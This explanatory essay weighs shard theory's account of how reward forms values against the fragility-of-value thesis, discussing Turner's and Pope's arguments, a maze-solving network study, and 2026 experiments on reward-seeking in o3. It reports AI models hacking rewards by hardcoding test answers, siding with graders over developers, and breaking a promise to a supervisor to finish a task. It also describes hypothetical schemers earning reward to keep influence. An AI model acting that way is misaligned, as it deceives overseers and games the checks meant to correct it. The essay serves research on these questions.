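# Shard theory's account of human values as a challenge to the fragility of value

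## The fragility claim and a child who learns to want juice

Shard theory is a hypothesis about how people come to have values. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, published it in 2022. They hold that a person's values are many separate influences on decisions. Reward builds up each influence in particular situations during the person's lifetime, and each is strongest in similar situations.

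The hypothesis bears on AI safety because AI systems also learn from reward. Daniel Filan, interviewing Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023), described shard theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. If simple rewards give a child human values, they might also give a machine acceptable ones, without anyone first having to write down exactly what humans value. That hope conflicts with an older claim that human value is fragile.

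### The fragility claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in a 2009 blog essay, *Value is Fragile*, that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. His best-known example is a mind that has almost every human value but doesn't dislike doing the same thing over and over. It would settle on one highly optimized experience and replay it until the end of time. Another of his imagined minds wants the feeling of discovery or of helping a friend, but doesn't care whether it has discovered anything or helped anyone. Yudkowsky held that more than one possible omission would be fatal to the future's value, though not that every omission would be.

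He also anticipated the reply that a superintelligence would notice how pointless endless repetition is. An efficient agent explores its options as long as exploring is useful, then keeps using the best one it has found. On his account, the human wish for novelty for its own sake is a peculiar product of evolution, and most possible agents that maximize some expected score would lack it.

A comparison with telephone numbers often accompanies the thesis, though it does not come from the 2009 essay. Yudkowsky published it in the long version of his conference paper *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). He imagined a list of human values that was almost right and compared it to a phone number with one wrong digit. A caller who gets nine digits of Yudkowsky's ten-digit number right may not reach a person who is 90 percent similar to him. He called this the one-wrong-number problem. That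 same year, he used the comparison in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson to make a different point, that 90 percent of what makes a human does not give 90 percent of a scientist (*Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*). Issawiki's *One wrong number problem* quotes both uses.

The comparison fits only if values combine the way digits in a phone number do. One online commenter suggested instead that a person's liking for fishing and liking for snorkeling are fairly independent, so losing one is like losing an entry from a phone book, which leaves the rest usable. Boredom is a hard case for this view. An agent that loses boredom keeps its other values but produces a worthless future, because boredom governed how the agent pursued all of them.

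In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) defined value fragility more carefully, as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimization. If the considered values of two agents, A and B, differ slightly, the claim is that a future optimized very intensely for A's values will by default be low in value by B's.

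Carlsmith treated this as separate from whether A and B would come to agree if they thought longer. They might start far apart and converge, but fragility would still hold for any pair that did not. He also thought that the word "extreme" matters to the claim. Making paperclips, the stock example of an alien goal, is so far from human values that even a mild pursuit of it yields little that humans want. But an AI with a slightly skewed concept of being helpful, harmless and honest may behave much like one with the correct concept until it searches far enough for the difference to affect what it does.

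The definition leads to a prediction of disaster when combined with two premises. The first is that a powerful agent will search so hard that it exploits any error in its goal. The second is that training is unlikely to produce values close enough to ours. Pope and Turner dispute both. They answer the first by arguing that a trained agent need not be searching for the highest score on anything, an argument that depends on what a value is. They answer the second by pointing to children, who come to care about other people and about things in the world without anyone having specified those values exactly.

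### How reward could build a value

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. A learner acts in a situation and sometimes receives a reward, a signal that makes the behavior leading to it more likely in similar situations. Researchers call the learned mapping from situations to actions the policy; in AI it is usually a neural network. Many actions may precede a single reward, so the training procedure also needs a way to determine which of them to strengthen, called credit assignment. If a chess program receives one reward for winning after forty moves, credit assignment determines how much each move changes the policy.

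In *The shard theory of human values*, Pope and Turner assume that something similar happens in the brain. First, they assume that the cortex learns more or less from scratch. Genes lay out the large-scale plan, such as which regions connect to which, while the fine local wiring starts close to random. Second, they assume that the brain does self-supervised learning, which means it constantly predicts what it will experience next and corrects itself when it is wrong. This gives a person a world model, a representation of the surroundings that supports predictions. Third, they assume that the brain does reinforcement learning. Genetically fixed circuits in the brainstem and midbrain issue rewards, which strengthen the thoughts that led to them.

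The two infer from the first assumption that genes cannot hardcode most values. Turner had set out the reasoning earlier in 2022. To build in a fear of death directly, for example, the genome would need a circuit that detects when a person is thinking about dying. But each brain has to learn the concept of dying, and because the brain's initial wiring is random, the concept may end up in different neurons in different people. The genome is fixed before this learning starts, so it cannot specify which neurons to attach the fear to. It can attach rewards to signals whose location it does control, such as those from the taste buds.

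This argument depends on the assumption about the cortex. If genes lay out circuits for some concepts in advance, they can attach drives to those concepts too. Even if the assumption holds, it rules out only direct hardcoding, since genes could still push people toward particular values by determining what is rewarded.

The juice example shows how little the genes might need to supply. Pope and Turner assume one simple circuit that issues a reward when a hungry baby tastes sugar. At first the baby has no useful world model. She happens to grab a pouch of apple juice in front of her and sips from it, the circuit fires, and credit assignment strengthens the computations that moved her arm. After enough repetitions, she reflexively reaches for a juice pouch when it appears in the middle of her visual field. Juice behind her has no effect because nothing in her head represents it.

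Then her world model improves enough to represent juice that is out of sight. Suppose she turns around, for whatever reason, while her model places a pouch behind her. She sees the pouch and the old reflex takes over. The reward now strengthens both the reflex and the act of turning around when she believes there is juice behind her. Her habits have begun to depend on her world model as well as on what she sees.

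Planning develops from the same kinds of learning. By learning to predict her experience, the baby has learned what her movements cause. She can now form a new kind of rule, such as making a movement if it would bring a juice pouch into view. Following such rules leads to rewards, which strengthen the rules, and in time she can plan several steps in sequence.

Pope and Turner call the whole collection of juice-related influences a shard. A shard is a set of learned influences on decisions that share a history of reinforcement and become active in particular contexts. They use "value" more broadly than usual, for any contextual influence on decisions, including the pull a hungry person feels on passing a doughnut, whether or not the person endorses it on reflection.

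The sugar circuit is only one source of reward, so other shards form too. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary of the post, gives a social example. Seeing a friend smile triggers a reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that preceded it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. With repetition, a friendship shard forms in the same way as the juice shard.

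Several shards can be active at once, and they may favor different actions. A baby who turns toward the juice, then toward a friendly adult, then back toward the juice gets neither, so learning favors a way to settle on one plan. Pope and Turner describe shards as bidding for plans, meaning that an active juice shard makes the baby more likely to carry out plans that her world model predicts will end in drinking juice. Bidding is a metaphor for this effect and doesn't require a shard to be an agent with wishes of its own.

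The case has a consequence for wireheading, which means acting to trigger the reward signal itself instead of doing what it was meant to reward. Suppose the baby has grown up and someone offers her a wire that stimulates the sugar circuit directly. Her past rewards strengthened the computations that led to them, which were about juice pouches, not the circuit. Her world model may predict that the wire would fire the circuit, but it also predicts that she would drink less juice with the wire in her brain, so the juice shard bids against it. This reasoning applies only to someone who has never used the wire. Once she had used it, the reward would strengthen whatever led her to do so, and the theory would predict a wire shard. This case doesn't settle the larger dispute over whether trained agents in general pursue their reward.

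Pope and Turner offered the account as detailed speculation, and no experiment on babies supports it. They chose sugar because it is an easy example. A harder one is the shame a person may later feel about sending a drunken text message. The shame seems to act as a negative reward, yet the genome cannot contain a detector for embarrassing text messages. Pope and Turner acknowledged that they did not know how the reward system handles such cases. This is a sizable gap for the fragility debate, because the values people most want a machine to share are closer to shame and kindness than to a taste for sugar.

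### Why values depend on context

Pope and Turner tested the idea against familiar facts about adults. One comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in a pond, but few give the same sum to save a child in a distant country. Pope and Turner think an ordinary history of reward can explain this, without a special evolved adaptation for favoring people nearby. People are mostly rewarded for helping children face to face, perhaps because some crude built-in circuit responds to smiles. The resulting shard is most active when they can see a child, less active when they only know that a child exists, and even less active when they think of suffering somewhere in the world.

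The same feature would explain why nobody can write out a full list of their own values. Someone who tries draws on the shards that are active while they write. The resulting theory may fit those shards well but have absurd implications in a new situation, where other shards that the theory left out become active. On this view, the problem is the form of the list, because a utility function, a fixed rule that scores every possible outcome, poorly describes influences that come and go with the situation.

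Pope and Turner devised these explanations for facts they already knew, such as people's tendency to favor nearby children, which rival theories can also explain. A stronger test would be a prediction that conflicts with rival theories. Pope and Turner also left the implications for AI alignment to later posts.

### Heritability, pigeons and conditioning

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in 2022 that the theory gives genes too small a part. Behavior geneticists compare identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other more in some trait, genes probably account for part of the variation. A simple estimate of heritability, the share of variation in a population that goes with genetic differences, is

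h² = 2(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins. If the two correlations were 0.5 and 0.3, heritability would be 0.4. Miller pointed out that such studies find many human values to be heritable, and he argued that this sits badly with a theory in which values come from each person's own history of reward.

The finding is awkward for shard theory but does not refute it. Heritability measures how much of the variation between people goes with genetic differences, not how the genes act. A gene that made sugar slightly more rewarding would make a love of sweets heritable through the same process as in the juice case. Genes could similarly alter how rewarding a smile is, how fast a person learns, or which situations a person seeks out. The objection does show that the theory is incomplete, because Pope and Turner's post does not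 explain which of these routes accounts for the heritability of, for instance, religious belief.

An experiment with pigeons challenges the basic learning rule more directly. In 1969 the psychologists David and Harriet Williams lit a key for a few seconds and then gave a pigeon food, but if the pigeon pecked the key, the light went off and no food came. If reward strengthened only the behavior that led to it, the pigeons should have stopped pecking, but they continued. The usual explanation is that the light had come to signal food, and that pigeons peck at a signal for food whatever the pecking achieves. So some behavior becomes tied to a cue through association alone, which the juice case leaves out.

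ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compared shard theory with the research literature and found that its emphasis on context resembles known kinds of learning such as conditioning. But the theory does not address top-down influences in the brain, which may make the learning of values less local than it suggests. If general beliefs can reshape many values at once, a person who accepts Singer's drowning child argument might start caring about distant children without any history of rewarded encounters with them.

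### The dispute over ice cream

Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson from human tastes. Natural selection favored only the spread of genes, but the humans it produced hardly think about spreading their genes, and they love ice cream, which did not exist in the environment that shaped them. Sugar and fat were once good signs of useful food, so selection produced creatures that want both. His 2009 essay argues more generally that evolution turned the subgoals of reproduction into emotions that no longer depend on their original purpose. If an optimizer as persistent as evolution failed to instill the goal it selected for, engineers who train an AI toward one goal should expect to get a different one.

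In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a March 2023 response to a podcast interview, Pope argued that evolution is the wrong process to compare with AI training. Evolution adjusts genomes, not values. Genomes set up a reward system and a brain that learns, and the learning happens within a lifetime. On this account, a person comes to want more ice cream because eating it activates their reward circuitry. People who lived before ice cream had no hidden craving for it. Pope concluded that AI developers should not reward a system for doing things they do not want it to do.

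Yudkowsky's reply in the comments did not address this argument. He remarked on the post's length and asked Pope to name its strongest part, so that he could judge the rest by that sample. Like another commenter, he also wondered why Pope had answered simplified remarks from a podcast when more detailed versions of the arguments existed. Pope named a passage about whether current AI systems improve themselves, but said he would most like a response on evolution.

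Pope has the stronger argument on the narrow question. Developers train a neural network by adjusting the network itself, which is more like rewards shaping a single brain than like natural selection acting on genomes over thousands of generations. On that comparison, a taste for ice cream is what the rewards should have produced, so it is not evidence that training yields goals unrelated to what trainers reward.

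But Pope's reading does not fully answer Yudkowsky's worry. The sugar circuit worked well enough when sweet foods were fruit and honey, but it kept rewarding people for eating sugar once there was ice cream, when the results no longer served what selection had favored. Similarly, the reward a developer writes for an AI may reinforce things the developer never foresaw, and Pope's own theory predicts that the AI will come to want them. His advice is easy to follow only if the developer can tell which behavior the reward is strengthening in every situation the system will meet. Children also have an advantage over AI systems because they inherit roughly the same reward circuitry as the adults whose values they come to share.

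## A maze-solving network and the question of wanting reward

In his answer about ice cream, Pope assumed that a learner comes to want the things its rewards reinforce. If it came to want the reward itself, the worry about fragility would return. Suppose a developer trains a cleaning robot with an almost correct reward, such as one based on whether a camera sees trash. The flaw matters only where it misdirected the training if the robot wants a clean room, but if the robot wants the reward, covering the camera serves its goal as well as cleaning does. The developer would then need a reward function that stays safe however hard a powerful agent maximizes it.

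Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that want reward. He advised researchers to stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximize and instead ask how reward builds good motives inside an agent.

### Reward as a cause of habits

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it collects a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. In his example, a reward optimizer would rather have the brain's reward signal without eating pizza than eat pizza without the signal. The definition concerns choices, so an agent could meet it without explicitly representing reward.

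Suppose someone goes out for pizza with friends. The reward from the first bite strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "it would be fun to see my friends" or "the shop is nearby". If the person was also thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought gets stronger too, and Turner accepts that this is one way to become a reward optimizer. But reward doesn't create such thoughts automatically.

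A simple training rule called REINFORCE illustrates the point. After a policy π takes action a in situation s and receives reward R, the rule changes the network's adjustable numbers θ by

Δθ = α R ∇ log π(a | s)

where α is a small step size and the last term is the direction of change that makes the action more likely in that situation. R only scales the step, or reverses it when negative, and nothing in the rule tells the network to seek reward. Turner concludes that reward is a different kind of thing from a utility function. It changes the agent, and it need not describe what the agent is trying to achieve.

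His main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it whenever it puts trash in a can. The rewards strengthen routines such as grabbing trash that appears in the middle of its visual field. Later the robot works out that the button causes these changes. Turner sees no reason for it to press the button, much as the person in the juice case had no reason to accept the wire. Its past rewards strengthened computations about trash, and pressing the button would train it to press more and collect less trash.

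Pope added that the robot might still seize the button to stop anyone from using it to change its values. It would then be seeking power instead of reward, which is no safer for the trainer. The argument also holds only if the robot becomes interested in trash before it first presses the button. A robot that pressed the button by chance early in training would learn to press it again, so Turner recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the consequences of pressing it.

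### Theorems and selection

Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximize reward, and for some algorithms there are proofs that training converges on the best possible policy. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table with an estimated value V for every state and repeatedly updates it:

V(s) ← max over a of [r(s, a) + γ V(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that action a leads to, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Each update carries the value of a reward back to states one step earlier. Turner imagines an extremely rewarding drug on the far side of the world. After enough updates, its value reaches the agent's present location, and the best policy is to go and get it.

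The proof requires the algorithm to cover all the relevant states and actions. A real robot learns from what it tries, and it would soon destroy itself if it tried everything. Turner therefore thinks we can't infer from the theorems whether a real agent will learn to press its reward button. His argument removes the guarantee that a real agent will seek reward, but the agent might still come to do so in some other way.

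Another argument is that training selects for whatever earns high reward, so it should produce agents that aim at reward. Turner replied that evolution did not produce people who aim at spreading their genes, which is the fact behind Yudkowsky's ice cream example. Even if evolution is a poor model of AI training, as Pope holds, this one counterexample shows that selecting for something does not guarantee an agent that wants it.

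Turner also gave a more direct reply. Suppose an agent receives a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. An agent that wants reward, one that wants to reach the goal and one that wants red objects would all get the same reward. Training favors them equally, so which one it produces depends on something else, such as which concepts the agent learns first.

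Turner limited his claim in several ways. He expected intelligent agents to have some weaker values concerning reward, as many people do. In September 2023 he clarified in a note that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods. These methods, which include REINFORCE and the widely used proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjust a policy directly from rewards without using a model of the world to plan. He acknowledged that training on a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, since they would help with every task. He also wrote that he had not yet tried to analyze reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model, the approach developers now use to build most leading AI systems.

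### Cheese or the corner

Turner's essay contained no experiments, but he later supervised one. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network that another team had trained with PPO on 100,000 randomly generated mazes. The network received an image of the maze and chose each move. Reaching a piece of cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. During training the cheese was always in a five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner, but in the tests it could be anywhere.

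In some test mazes the network went to the cheese, and in others it went to the top right corner instead. To see whether this followed a pattern, the researchers took about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner fork at some square. They predicted the network's choice from the distance between the corner and the cheese and the distance between the fork and the cheese, measured both in a straight line and along the path. Their predictions were right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing cheese.

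Straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict whether the network reached it, even after accounting for path length, although only the path determines how many moves the network needs. So visual closeness seems to draw the network toward cheese, much as the baby at first reaches only for juice she can see.

The researchers also examined 128 channels about halfway through the network. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the maze. In 11 of them, high values marked the location of the cheese. They replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from other mazes. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40 percent of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place.

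Setting one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage to a high value often sent the network to the matching spot in the maze, even though the cheese was elsewhere. But spots far from the route to the top right were harder to target. Moving the real cheese also worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other circuits must track the cheese too.

In another experiment, Mini and colleagues computed how the network's activity differed with and without cheese, then subtracted that difference while the network ran. The network became much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding a similarly computed difference for the top right corner drew it further into that corner, and both edits still worked when applied together. But adding the cheese difference did not make the network seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference did not keep it from the corner.

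These results support a central idea of shard theory, because training with a single reward produced at least two goals whose influence varied with the situation. They provide much less evidence about whether agents want reward. The network had no reward button to press and could earn reward only by reaching the cheese, so it never had to choose between cheese and reward.

Defenders of the fragility of value can also cite the study, because it shows that an agent that doesn't pursue reward can still pursue something its designers never intended. The designers wanted the network to reach the cheese and rewarded it for doing so, but the trained network often ignored the cheese. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. It happened because the cheese and the corner always went together in the training mazes, not because the reward function was wrong.

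### Planning and broad training

Some systems do plan toward reward. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, searches through possible continuations of a game before it moves. Critics of Turner's essay cite it as a clear case of optimizing reward. Turner answered that the search relies on a network's learned estimates of who is winning, so the system pursues whatever those estimates track. The critics replied that a deep enough search reaches finished games, where the actual result replaces the estimate and removes its errors. The critics have the stronger argument, but in Go the reward is simply for winning, so the example can't show whether a planner would choose reward or winning if the two conflicted.

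Confining the claim to model-free training doesn't fully protect it either, because such training can produce a network that adapts to changes in reward without further training. For example, a task might have two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A network without memory, trained while the left lever gives the reward, keeps choosing left after the reward switches to the right. A network with memory, given a record of its past rewards and trained through many switches, learns to change levers after a few failures and continues to do so after training stops. The training rule does no planning, yet it produces a policy that uses evidence about reward to get more of it.

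Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, objected in December 2022 to Turner's answer about selection. He agreed that reward is not always the target, but argued that other features match reward perfectly only when training is narrow. In the maze, for example, placing cheese everywhere during training would make going to the corner a poor strategy, and adding programming and essay tasks would make going for cheese a poor one too. The more varied the tasks, the fewer features match reward on all of them, and the greater the advantage of an agent that works out what earns reward and does it.

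Another researcher replied that developers don't want reward hacking (scoring well in an unintended way) and will choose training methods that avoid it. Chan answered that developers have to judge the result by some measure, so they would also be selecting for a high score on that measure. His argument doesn't settle whether an agent would value reward for its own sake, since an agent with some other aim could also work out what earns reward. But it shows that Turner's example of the red object applies less as training broadens.

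### Models that already know about reward

Language models now often hack their rewards, for instance by hardcoding the answers to a test instead of writing a program that computes them. When many people asked Turner whether this refuted him, he replied that it is a different phenomenon. A model that hardcodes answers has found an unintended way to satisfy the test, while a reward optimizer would try to increase the reward number itself, perhaps by rewriting the code that calculates it. Anthropic once tried to lead a Claude model step by step toward editing its own reward function, and the model did so in far fewer than 1 percent of trials.

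Turner later gave up one of his 2022 arguments, which assumed that a learner forms its main values before it has any concept of reward, as children do. But a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so the training can strengthen thoughts about reward that the model already has. He also worries that a model that has read many descriptions of reward-obsessed AI might come to behave that way.

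*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, describes a way this could happen. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, some of a model's motives may come from the characters in its training text, whereas the baby in the juice case starts without any such characters to draw on.

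Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. To disprove this, a system would have to choose reward over the task more than 70 percent of the time in varied settings. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for example by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it. His 2022 definition did not require attempts to influence the signal, so a model that openly did whatever its grader rewarded, at the expense of the task, could be a reward optimizer by that definition and still not count against the new prediction.

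### Different motives, same reward

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) put these possibilities into one framework. They treat an AI as a mixture of cognitive patterns, or computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence when it causes behavior that leads training to strengthen it. To predict which motives will survive, they ask what each would make the AI do during training and how much reward that would earn.

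Different motives can do equally well by this standard. A reward-seeker does what it believes will earn reward. A schemer has a long-term goal, such as gaining power, and earns reward to keep its influence once people start using the system. A kludge is a patchwork of narrower motives, such as passing tests in one setting and pleasing a reward model in another, which together produce the same high-scoring behavior. Shard theory predicts something like a kludge, and the maze network is a very simple example.

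If the reward function is flawed, the motive the developer intended gets less reward than all of these. Suppose some of the tests in a programming task are wrong. A model that tries only to write correct code gets less reward than one that also satisfies the faulty tests. A flawed reward function can therefore favor the wrong motive even if the resulting agent has no interest in reward.

Mallen and Shlegeris gave a reason, similar to Chan's, to expect training to favor reward-seeking over kludges. When a kludge meets a new kind of task, it may have no motive that fits, while a reward-seeker can work out what will be rewarded. Each time this happens, training strengthens the more general motive. But they also thought it plausible that developers use only a few kinds of reward, in which case a small kludge would be enough. Narrow habits also take less computation than reasoning about reward,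 and a model that never tries a particular hack is never rewarded for it. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), acknowledges that the framework leaves out reflection, which might be the main source of an AI's motives.

### When the grader and the developer disagree

Evidence from language models has begun to bear directly on the question. On OpenAI's alignment blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya (2026) described how the company's reasoning model o3 changed during a period of reinforcement learning before any safety training. In its written reasoning, the model referred more and more often to how someone might grade or monitor its work, even on tasks where its reasoning did not get longer. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare throughout, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell from the reasoning why the model took misaligned actions.

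In *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* (2026), researchers asked versions of o3 for one kind of number while a hint indicated that a different kind would earn reward. Copies saved late in training followed the hint more often than earlier copies, and more often than the finished o3, which had also gone through safety training. The late copies sometimes followed the hint even when the instructions said doing so would be misaligned. The researchers cautioned that the model's reasoning was convoluted enough to allow almost any interpretation of its motives. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that had misbehaved during a test seemed mainly interested in how the test was scored.

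Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a measure that does not depend on what a model writes about its reasons. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader rewards some behavior and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. If R is how often a copy shows the behavior, the measure is

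gap = R(grader for, leadership against) − R(grader against, leadership for)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. A late copy of o3, again from before safety training, broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early copy, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

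The researchers also tested the model on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the model again became more likely to side with the grader, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. Training a model to hack its rewards had a similar effect. On one style choice, the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

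Højmark and colleagues also cite a finding similar to the one about the cheese channels. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5 represents the grader internally, and that steering the model against this representation changed its behavior and lowered the reward it earned in training.

This is much closer to wanting reward than anything in the maze study. Changing what a model believed about its grader changed what it did, even when it had also learned that its developers wanted the opposite. The result counts against Turner's expectation that reward-related motives would stay secondary, at least for this model on these tasks. But the evidence of growth during training comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises. The measure also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval in itself from one that uses approval to protect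 some other goal.

Højmark and colleagues add that reward-seeking can depend on context. A model may reason about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation. A shard theorist can describe this as a reward shard that formed because the model already had the concept of reward. That explanation came after the fact, however, and the 2022 essay gave no reason to expect so strong an effect.

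The motive behind reward hacking matters because different motives could lead a more capable system to behave very differently. According to the follow-up to Mallen and Shlegeris's post, a consistent reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward as they became available, which might include manipulating people or taking control from them. A patchwork of habits tuned to its training would be unlikely to pursue such unfamiliar strategies competently. The o3 results fit either description, since a patchwork with one part that tracks the grader in programming tasks would also have broken the promise.

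## Two schoolchildren and the need for exact values

The o3 experiments raised the question of whether a model wants its grader's approval or wants to do the task well. In 2022, Turner used two imaginary schoolchildren to argue that this difference determines how exact an AI's values have to be.

Suppose a mother could directly set the motives of her son, who plays around at school and gets into trouble. She could make him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, or about actually working hard and behaving well. Turner called the first boy evaluation-child and the second value-child.

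At first both children learn and behave. Evaluation-child chooses plans by consulting a mental model of his mother, which rates each plan for hard work and good behavior. The model is accurate enough to include her weaknesses. She has a crush on the gym teacher, which slightly raises her opinion of any plan that puts him near the gym, so he works a little less and spends more time there. As he gets smarter, he finds bigger errors in the model. Turner imagines that a strange pattern of scribbles on a blackboard, combined with a tilt of the head, makes the model return a rating of ten million, when good plans usually get eight or nine. Evaluation-child has no reason to reject this plan, because a high rating is all he wants.

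This is a different problem from pressing a reward button, because his mother never has to see the blackboard. The evaluation can even be hypothetical, such as how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan after thinking about it. Turner calls an agent a grader-optimizer if it aims for a high score from some evaluation of its plans. Someone can use an evaluation without being a grader-optimizer, as when a man thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun. He would be a grader-optimizer if his only goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as most fun.

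To make evaluation-child work hard, the mother needs an evaluation that no plan he can imagine will fool. Turner estimated about a 95 percent chance that developers will fail to train a grader this secure, and about 90 percent even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the agent. He also noticed that the difficulty hardly depends on the goal. A powerful agent that maximizes someone's evaluation of how well it pets dogs or plays tic-tac-toe would also look for ways to fool that evaluation. He concluded that the trouble comes from designing agents this way, whereas the fragility thesis attributes it to the complexity of human values.

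Value-child consults his world model instead, and drops a plan if the model predicts that he would not work hard. He can still make terrible mistakes. One reader suggested that he might read popular neuroscience, decide that surgery would cure his distractions, and ask a friend to operate on his brain. Turner agreed that this could happen, but he claims that value-child, unlike evaluation-child, isn't looking for plans that fool him.

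### Errors and the breadth of search

When someone chooses from a list, the option with the highest estimated value tends to be one whose value was overestimated, a problem called the optimizer's curse. Turner accepts that no agent can avoid it entirely. If he is grumpy while considering one of three research projects, he may choose a worse one, but he doesn't expect the mistake to kill him.

A calculation of the author's own, which does not come from Turner, shows when the curse becomes dangerous. Give each plan a true value V and an evaluation error E, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The agent considers n plans and chooses the one with the highest score, V + E. If m is the average size of the largest of n standard normal draws, then

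expected true value of the chosen plan = m / √2

On average, half of the winning score is true value and half is error. The expected true value is about 1.09 with 10 plans and 3.44 with a million. The agent overestimates the plan it chooses, but it still gains by searching more.

Now let one plan in 100,000 be worthless but score 100.

| Plans considered | Expected true value with normal errors only | Chance of meeting a worthless plan that scores 100 | Expected true value with such plans included |
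|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.01% | 1.09 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 9.5% | 2.46 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 99.995% | about 0 |

An agent that considers 10 plans almost never encounters a worthless one, but an agent that considers a million almost always chooses one. The harm therefore depends on the kind of error as well as the breadth of the search. A standard remedy is to discount high estimates, which works if the agent knows how its errors are distributed. With the first kind of error, halving every score makes the estimates correct on average. With the second kind, halving doesn't help, because a worthless plan scored at 100 still beats every ordinary plan when its score is cut to 50.

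The calculation assumes that the agent draws plans at random. A grader-optimizer would do worse, because it would deliberately look for the plans that score 100. Turner thinks value-child would do better.

### Why value-child might not need exact values

One of his reasons is that an imperfect influence can be good enough. He describes a candy shard made of thousands of small rules. One makes a person grab candy they see in front of them. Another makes them plan to get candy when they are hungry and believe some is available. A third makes them salivate if they hear the word "candy" while fairly hungry. The person would still value candy without the third rule, and probably would even if many other rules disappeared or one started to respond to "sweets" instead. But if flowers replaced candy throughout the shard, the person might eat flowers when hungry.

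Turner makes the same point about school. One student cares slightly more about grades and practices test-taking tricks, while another cares slightly more about learning and forgets a quiz because of a physics book. Both will probably learn a lot and get good grades.

He also argues that values direct an agent's optimization and are not its target. A shard is one part of a person's policy. It makes some actions more likely in some contexts, but it need not score or rank outcomes. He therefore calls "maximize my candy value" a type error, a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of object, such as taking the square root of a word. Someone could search for whatever makes the candy shard's neurons fire hardest, but they would probably find a bizarre stimulus rather than a future with a lot of candy.

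Turner's remaining claim is that when an agent can think about its own thinking, its values influence what it thinks about next, because choosing a thought is a decision. He imagines value-child arriving at school to find his friends talking about the video game Fortnite. The child predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about the game in math class, so he finds an excuse to leave. Similarly, a reflective agent would not spend an hour imagining in detail a superintelligence designed to manipulate it, if it could predict that this would end badly by its present values. It needs only a rough idea of which thoughts are dangerous, whereas an agent that rates every possible plan has to consider the dangerous ones in full.

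This protection can fail when one shard misleads another. For example, a taste for luxury might lead someone to justify buying a golden laptop on the grounds that the purchase would stimulate the economy and so help people. Turner recognizes this as ordinary motivated reasoning. A clever outsider could also fool value-child, who avoids such traps only as far as he can foresee them.

There may be a way around the type error. One commenter imagined a pandemic closing the school and value-child moving to a tropical island with a grandmother who never disciplines him. Without the situations that used to activate his habits, he would have to notice what those habits were for and adopt "working hard" as an explicit goal to keep doing it, and an agent can try to maximize such a goal. Another commenter answered that existing shards would still have to make him adopt the goal and keep it in mind.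 That is probably true, but he could still try to maximize the goal. Turner shows that an agent can have a value without maximizing it, but this leaves open what a reflective agent will turn its values into. A contributor to *What should we think about shard theory*, a later online discussion, accepts that current language models are not maximizers but expects greater intelligence and reflection to make such systems more coherent by default.

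### Wrong values without a grader

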